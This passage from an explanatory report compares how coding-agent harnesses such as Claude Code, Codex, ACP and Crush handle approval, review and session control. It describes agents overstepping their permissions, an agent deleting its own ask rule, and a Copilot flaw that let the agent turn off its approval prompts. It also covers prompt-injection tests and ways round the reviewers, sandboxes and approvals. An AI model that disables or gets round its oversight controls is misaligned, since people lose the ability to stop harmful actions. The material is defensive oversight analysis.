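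Suppose *N* is 10,000 and *h* is 0.1%, so that 10 calls are harmful and 9,990 are harmless. The share is invented, and the calculation assumes that every harmful call reaches the reviewer. For Claude Code's two-stage classifier, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on ordinary internal traffic:

- Harmful calls let through: 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.17 = 1.7
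- Harmless calls blocked: 10,000 × 0.999 × 0.004 = about 40

Other published rates give these results:

| Reviewer and test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful calls let through | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter alone, real overstepping | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.7 | 849 |
| Claude Code, both stages, real overstepping | 17% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 40 |
| Claude Code, both stages, synthetic data theft | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 40 |
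| Claude Code, commands from the tester study | 11% | Not published | 1.1 | Unknown |
| Codex, synthetic overstepping | 9.7% | At most 0.07% | 1.0 | At most 7 |
| Paid testers | 86.4% | Not published | 8.6 | Unknown |

The top two rows show that the slower stage of Claude Code's classifier avoids about 809 needless blocks but lets through about one more harmful call. That is a good trade-off for test runs but a bad one if the extra call deletes a production table.

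The Codex figure for false alarms is an upper limit because it counts every refusal as a mistake. The Codex miss rate covers only calls that the reviewer sees, so it excludes harmful actions that the sandbox allows without review. The table is a poor basis for ranking the two products because each company used its own test cases.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of case. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in deliberately ambiguous scenarios, though ordinary sessions are unlikely to contain so many hard cases.

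False alarms also add up in long sessions. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 reviewed harmless calls would produce 20 refusals, enough to return Claude Code to manual approval. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, so three straight refusals more likely mean the agent keeps trying something the classifier blocks.

The most worrying misses for the migration are those in which the classifier detects the danger but wrongly treats the user as having consented. Anthropic found this error in most of the misses it examined. In one, the user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work. A classifier could easily make the same mistake with the developer's request to apply a migration, treating it as covering the production database although the developer never named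 it.

Automatic reviewers also face attacks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without the reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of what the reviewer adds. The reviewer made a clear difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, though OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

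### Approving every action or watching and intervening

The argument for approving every action is strongest when actions can't be undone, because even a quick interrupt comes after some data has changed. Yan's experiment suggests that people can stop more than half of an agent's bad actions when they see few approval prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be less safe for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

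But few people seem able to keep that up. In the tester study, the automatic reviewer alone missed 116 dangerous commands out of 1,053 commands. People refused only six of those 116, so the reviewer and the tester together would have missed 110. Asking a tired person to confirm everything the reviewer approves would therefore add many interruptions and very little protection.

Supporters of watching and intervening point out that a person can focus their attention where it matters. Anthropic gives this reason for opposing rules that would require a person to approve every action. In *Magentic-UI*, a simulated user with a human-written plan for each task raised the agent's success rate from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from advice on the plan before work began, and the simulated user also supplied an answer when the agent had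 none.

Watching an agent has worked less well when people have to spot the problem themselves. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions when the screen changed quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent in real time often demands more than people can manage. None of the usage studies shows how often an interruption comes in time to prevent damage.

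Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. For the migration, it is probably better to use the automatic reviewer for the test fixes and require a person's approval for the few commands that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API appeared irreversible. If that share held here, the developer would see about 80 prompts in 10,000 calls, few enough to read properly. The harness won't detect every irreversible call, but an ask rule can cover a known command such as `./migrate.sh`. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

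## Who may observe a session and who may control it

An ask rule can make the harness wait for a person before it runs the migration, but the rule doesn't determine which person. A session may have the developer's phone, a colleague's editor and a company dashboard connected at once. Several people may be able to answer, including some who connected only to watch.

The table combines what the Codex, Claude and Agent Client Protocol (ACP) documents allow each party to do. A viewer here is someone who only needs to follow the session, and "unspecified" means the documents don't settle the question.

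| Operation | Viewer | Controlling user | Application developer | Administrator | The agent | Text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the application keeps the events | Some logs; live access unspecified | Its own conversation | No |
| Send a prompt | Codex: yes. ACP: unspecified | Yes | Yes, in code | Unspecified | To its subagents | No, but the model may follow it |
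| Interrupt | Codex: yes. ACP: unspecified | Yes | Yes, in code | Unspecified | Its subagents | No |
| Approve | Codex: yes. ACP: unspecified | Yes | Yes, in code | Can require approval; answering unspecified | No | No |
| Change mode | Codex: yes. ACP: unspecified | Yes, within limits | Yes, in code | Can limit the choice | In ACP, yes | No |
| Change standing rules | Codex: yes. ACP: unspecified | Yes | Yes, in code | Can override some of the user's rules | Should not, but protection is incomplete | No |

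### Who can connect

The simplest connection is the pipe between a harness and the program that launched it. It needs no password, because other programs have no access to it. A Unix socket is more open. OpenAI's *app server* puts Codex's socket in Codex's own folder by default, and the operating system's file permissions normally determine which accounts can open it. A colleague with a separate account on the same machine usually couldn't open it, but any program running under the developer's account might be able to. That could include a command the agent starts, so the sandbox also has to block access to the socket.

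Still more programs can try to connect to a network port on the developer's machine, including scripts on web pages the developer visits. Browsers add an `Origin` header naming the website to these requests, and OpenAI documents that Codex rejects any request containing one. Editors and terminals don't normally send the header. This check blocks web pages, but other programs can omit the header, so the port also needs a token.

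Codex accepts two kinds of token over WebSocket. A capability token is a secret string, and anyone who has it can connect. The server can read the string from a file or store only its hash, which can be used to check the token but not to connect in its place. A signed bearer token contains a signature made with a secret that the server also has, and the server can check who issued the token and for which service. Codex checks either kind before the `initialize` handshake. According to OpenAI, the Codex client sends a token only over an encrypted connection or within the same machine, since anyone who intercepted an unencrypted token could reuse it.

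In April 2026, though, a Codex server listening on an outside address accepted WebSocket connections without a token or other authentication by default, so anyone who could reach the port could have approved the migration. OpenAI said this default applied "during rollout" and told users to configure authentication before exposing a server. By May, OpenAI advised against exposing the App Server directly on a shared or public network and recommended using SSH or a private network instead. The default may differ between versions, so a team should test whether its server rejects connections without a token before relying on it to do so.

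Agent Client Protocol's *Streamable HTTP WebSocket Transport*, a proposal for remote connections, leaves authentication to other layers, such as HTTP headers. Each connection and session has an id, but these ids are "not auth tokens". A server that accepted a session id as proof of permission would be unsafe, because session ids appear in session lists and probably in logs. The proposal defers web origin checks to its last phase, so anyone building a server before then has to add them.

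Other servers also make authentication optional. Alibaba Cloud's *HTTP Transport* describes an ACP server that requires a token only if someone has set one. This is convenient on a laptop, but people can easily forget to set a token when they move the server to a shared machine.

Logging out may not end access to work in progress, because Agent Client Protocol does not guarantee what happens to running sessions. A developer who starts the migration from a borrowed computer should close the session before logging out.

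### What a connection allows

A connected Codex client can have more power than the agent. The agent's commands normally run in the sandbox, and some need approval. A client can use `thread/shellCommand` to run commands that ignore the session's sandbox policy. It can also write and delete files anywhere the server's account can, edit the user's `config.toml`, install plugins, and start a session with the approval policy `never`.

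OpenAI's list of methods doesn't separate clients that watch a session from clients that control it. Suppose a colleague connects to see whether the tests pass, and the agent asks to run `./migrate.sh --database production`. The harness can hold the command for approval, but the colleague's client could approve it or run the same command through `thread/shellCommand`. A client can decline notifications, but this doesn't limit what it may do.

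This is reasonable for an editor on the developer's own machine, because the developer can already run anything there from a terminal. It is a poor fit for a dashboard on an office wall. A team that wants a view-only display could put its own small server between the display and Codex. That server would forward notifications and requests to read the history, and refuse everything else.

Phone access has stricter rules on who can connect, but in May 2026 a paired phone could still start sessions, steer the agent and approve commands. OpenAI requires the developer to pair the phone by scanning a QR code shown on the computer and signing in to the same ChatGPT account and workspace on both devices, with any multi-factor authentication the account requires. In a company workspace, an administrator may first have to enable remote control.

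Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Remote from Beta to GA*, adds that each combination of phone and computer needs its own pairing. Pairing a phone with the developer's laptop therefore doesn't give the phone access to a database server under the same account. To pair with a server that has no screen, the developer runs a command that prints a one-time code, which expires after five minutes in Vaughan's example.

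The phone reaches the computer through a relay that OpenAI runs, so the computer doesn't need a port open to the internet. The relay keeps strangers out, but not someone who picks up the developer's unlocked phone. Pairings made since June 8, 2026 survive app updates, so an old phone may keep its access for a long time. The developer can manage connected devices in the settings on the computer and should remove phones no longer in use.

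### Viewers and controllers

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) doesn't specify how many clients may share a session. Under its *Session Setup*, the agent may allow several connections to a session, reject the new one, or end the session on the older one. A developer who opens the session on a phone might therefore lose it in the editor. The *ACP v2 Draft* makes sharing easier by giving a message the same id for the client that sent it and for any others observing.

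joaommartins, in *RFD*, proposed a fuller design in February 2026. A client would attach to a live session as either a controller or an observer. Controllers could send prompts and answer approval requests, while observers received a read-only stream. The session would continue as long as one controller remained.

Another contributor, anna239, questioned the need for two roles, because the protocol's designers would have to decide for every new kind of event whether observers should receive it, and a client that didn't want to answer approval requests could just ignore them. The author agreed. In the late March version, which joaommartins set out in *Multi-Client Session Attach*, every client receives every event and can prompt the agent or answer an approval request.

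The revised design is easier to build, but it relies on view-only clients not to send commands. A compromised or buggy dashboard can therefore approve the migration. The objection about events doesn't require removing the roles. A proxy could send every event to everyone and still refuse prompts and approvals from observers, so nobody would have to decide who may see each new kind of event.

Observers could reasonably be allowed to interrupt a session but not control it in any other way. A colleague who notices the word `production` in the command should be able to stop it, even without the right to approve anything. In the February version, observers had read-only access, so that colleague could only have told someone else. Stopping a command can leave a migration half finished, but waiting for an authorised person is usually worse.

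In both versions, a proxy, which is a program between the agent and its clients, handles the sharing. The proxy holds the agent's single connection and copies messages to every attached client, so existing agents need no changes. It must accept only clients that authenticate as the session's owner or have explicit authorisation, and connections between machines must be encrypted. Limits on what an authorised client may do are left for later.

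A client also chooses how much history to receive when it attaches. It can request everything, only the items waiting for an answer, only what followed a particular message, or nothing. These options save time and bandwidth, but they don't restrict access. If a test printed the database password an hour ago, a client that requests the full history may receive the password.

At least two programmers have built versions of the proposed design. ElleNajt uses one to mirror sessions to a phone and lets every client control the session. smagnuso, who connected editors, a web page and Slack to one agent, pointed out that the proposal includes a notice for when a client leaves but none for when one joins. A developer could therefore be sharing a session with someone new without knowing it. The proposal has not become part of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), whose proposal log had no entry for it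 in November 2026.

### When two people answer differently

Under the attach proposal, the proxy sends an approval request to every client and accepts the first answer. Suppose the agent asks to run a migration that names the wrong database. If a colleague clicks "allow once" and the developer clicks "reject" 0.3 seconds later, the proxy passes on the approval, discards the rejection and tells the other clients which client answered first and what it chose.

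A slightly faster refusal would have prevented any changes, but the developer now has to interrupt a running migration. If the script changes 500 rows a second, the developer presses stop five seconds after it starts, and the process takes another three seconds to end, the script will have changed 500 × 8 = 4,000 rows.

Accepting the first answer is simple and avoids a conflict that the agent can't resolve, but it favours whoever clicks fastest, who may have read the command least carefully. This hardly matters for routine test commands. For the migration, it would be safer to accept approval only from a named person and refusal from anyone, but the proposal has no such rule.

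The reverse order should be harmless, but it caused a bug in Crush, a coding agent made by the company Charm. Rocha, in *fix(permissions): make permission resolution idempotent across clients*, describes the repair. Before it, events could have gone like this:

1. The developer refuses the migration, and the harness doesn't run it.
2. The colleague's answer, "allow for session", arrives a moment later. The harness announces that the request has been granted, although it has already announced the refusal.
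3. The harness also stores the colleague's answer as a standing approval for the session.
4. The agent tries the migration again. The harness finds the standing approval and runs the command without asking.

The developer's refusal would have protected the database only until the next attempt. The stored approval recorded the session, tool, action and path, but not the text of the command, so a different shell command might also have matched it.

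In the repaired version, the first answer removes the request from the harness's list of pending requests in a single step. Any later answer has no effect, and the harness notifies the client that sent it that someone else resolved the request. Only the first answer can create a standing approval. One of the new tests refuses a request, sends a late session-wide approval, repeats the request and checks that the harness asks for approval again.

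The same update fixed a second error, which swapped one-time and session-wide approvals in transit when a client used a remote Crush server. Someone who clicked "allow once" for the migration could have allowed later calls as well. The dialog would have looked correct, so a client should also list the standing approvals that the harness has stored.

Other systems handle late answers similarly. In Rivet's *Approvals*, the first valid response takes effect, and any later one gets `not_pending` with a reason. The client can then tell the developer that the refusal came too late, rather than close the dialog as if it had worked.

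Sometimes a request disappears before anyone answers it. smagnuso found that the proposal's message for resolved requests can include a chosen option but not a cancellation. If the proxy restarted while the migration was waiting, every client would need to close its dialog, but the message couldn't include the reason. smagnuso suggested adding a reason and an outcome such as `cancelled`.

### What administrators can require

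A company may not want each developer to decide how closely to supervise an agent. Codex reads administrators' requirements from a file called `requirements.toml` or from device-management software, which companies use to configure employees' computers. The requirements can include lists of allowed settings, fixed values for particular features, and limits on network use. For example, an administrator can stop developers from choosing the policy under which Codex never prompts for approval by leaving it off the list of allowed settings.

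A client can read these requirements through the App Server, so an editor can hide choices that Codex would refuse. OpenAI lists methods for changing the user's settings but none for changing the requirements. But a client can also write files directly, so the operating system has to prevent the developer's account from editing the requirements file.

Anthropic lets an organisation require approval for particular connector tools, which link Claude to outside services. According to Anthropic, every call to such a tool goes to the application's `canUseTool` callback, even if an allow rule matches or the session is in `bypassPermissions` mode. Claude Code also tells the callback that the organisation's policy is why it is asking. If the session is in `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses the call instead.

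This requirement covers the migration only if the agent reaches the database through that connector. A shell command such as `./migrate.sh` needs a separate rule. The callback is also ordinary code, so a programmer could write one that returns "allow" for every call, which would satisfy the organisation's setting without anyone seeing the call. A company that wants a person to decide has to check its applications as well as its settings.

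The application's programmer can also weaken a project's rules by accident. Suppose the database team puts an ask rule for `./migrate.sh` in the project's settings file. The Agent SDK loads that file by default, but if the programmer lists the settings sources explicitly and leaves out `"project"`, the rule doesn't apply in that application, though it may still apply in other clients.

Anthropic also builds some limits into the harness. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in `bypassPermissions` mode under root, the administrator account, unless it detects a recognised sandbox. This limits the damage from combining root access with bypassed permissions, but an ordinary account with the live database's password can still change every row.

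### Records of who decided

After a bad migration, the company will want to know who approved it. The attach proposal recommends recording the approver in a field called `resolvedBy`, which contains a client's id, name and version. The client supplies its own name and can assign its own id. If the record reads "notification-dashboard", the company knows the name given by the program that answered, but may not know who was using it.

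Shared accounts make this worse because the proposal lets clients attach if they authenticate as the session's owner. A developer and a colleague who use the same account would look like one person with two devices. Explicitly authorising the colleague's own account would let the record distinguish them, provided the proxy stores the account alongside the client's name.

Codex has a similar field, the name a client sends in the `initialize` handshake, which identifies the client in OpenAI's compliance logs. OpenAI asks developers of new enterprise integrations to contact it so it can add them to a list of known clients. The name identifies only the program, such as VS Code, so a company reviewing activity in the logs would still need the user account to identify the person.

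A useful record also has to show how the action was approved. The migration may have run because a person clicked "allow", an automatic reviewer approved it, or an answer from last week became a standing rule. In the last case, the log should point to the original answer, since nobody looked at the new command. The record should include the exact command and folder too.

A log file on the developer's laptop is convenient for reopening a session but weak evidence in a dispute, because programs with access to the developer's files may be able to change it. The attach proposal suggests connecting a client that only logs events. If that client ran on another machine, altering the laptop's log would not change the client's copy.

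### Keeping the agent away from its own controls

An agent that can edit the file containing an ask rule can remove the rule. It may do this without bad intentions. If a developer asks it to get a migration working and the rule keeps interrupting the command, the agent may treat deleting the rule as part of the job. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot that could let the agent turn off its own approval prompts.

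A coding agent needs to edit project files, and some control settings are stored in project files. Claude Code treats certain locations, including its own settings folder, as protected paths, and even `acceptEdits` mode doesn't automatically approve writes to them. The developer may get a prompt before the agent changes a rule, and that prompt is worth reading more carefully than one for a test file.

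A script can still get around this check, so Anthropic recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system for firm protection. Codex keeps its rules in the developer's home directory, outside the project, so a sandbox limited to the project can block changes to them. But a command that matches a Codex allow rule runs outside the sandbox, so a broad rule, such as one allowing all `python` commands, would remove this protection.

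For the migration, the safest place for the ask rule is a file that neither the agent nor the developer's account can change.

Text the agent reads should have no authority over the controls. A file might contain the sentence "The developer has approved this migration". The model may treat this as true, but the harness should release the migration command only if a client approves the pending request or a rule someone set beforehand allows it. Under ACP, agents likewise shouldn't treat model output or replayed history as permission to work outside the session's folders, and should send a permission request instead.

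Some text does affect the harness directly, because the harness reads it as configuration. A downloaded project can include its own Claude settings, so Claude Code applies the project's allow rules only if the user has trusted the folder. A project can also suggest an MCP server for the agent to use, and starting that server means running a program. Under ACP, clients should not pass on such a suggestion until the user has approved the exact command, its arguments and the names of its environment variables.

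### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment, education, access to essential services and the operation of critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be classed as high-risk, while a coding agent that repairs an online shop's tests normally would not.

Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for faults, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

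Reaching a "safe state" requires more than a quick interrupt. In the example, the interrupt left the table partly in the old format and partly in the new one. Besides a stop button, a high-risk system that changed records this way would probably need transactions or a tested way to restore the records.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An interface that accepts the first answer from any connected client makes this duty harder to meet, because the person who answers may not be the one the deployer assigned. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where these are under their control.

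The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The attach proposal closes a request after one answer, so it would need a new rule to support this requirement.

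For the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices, they moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.
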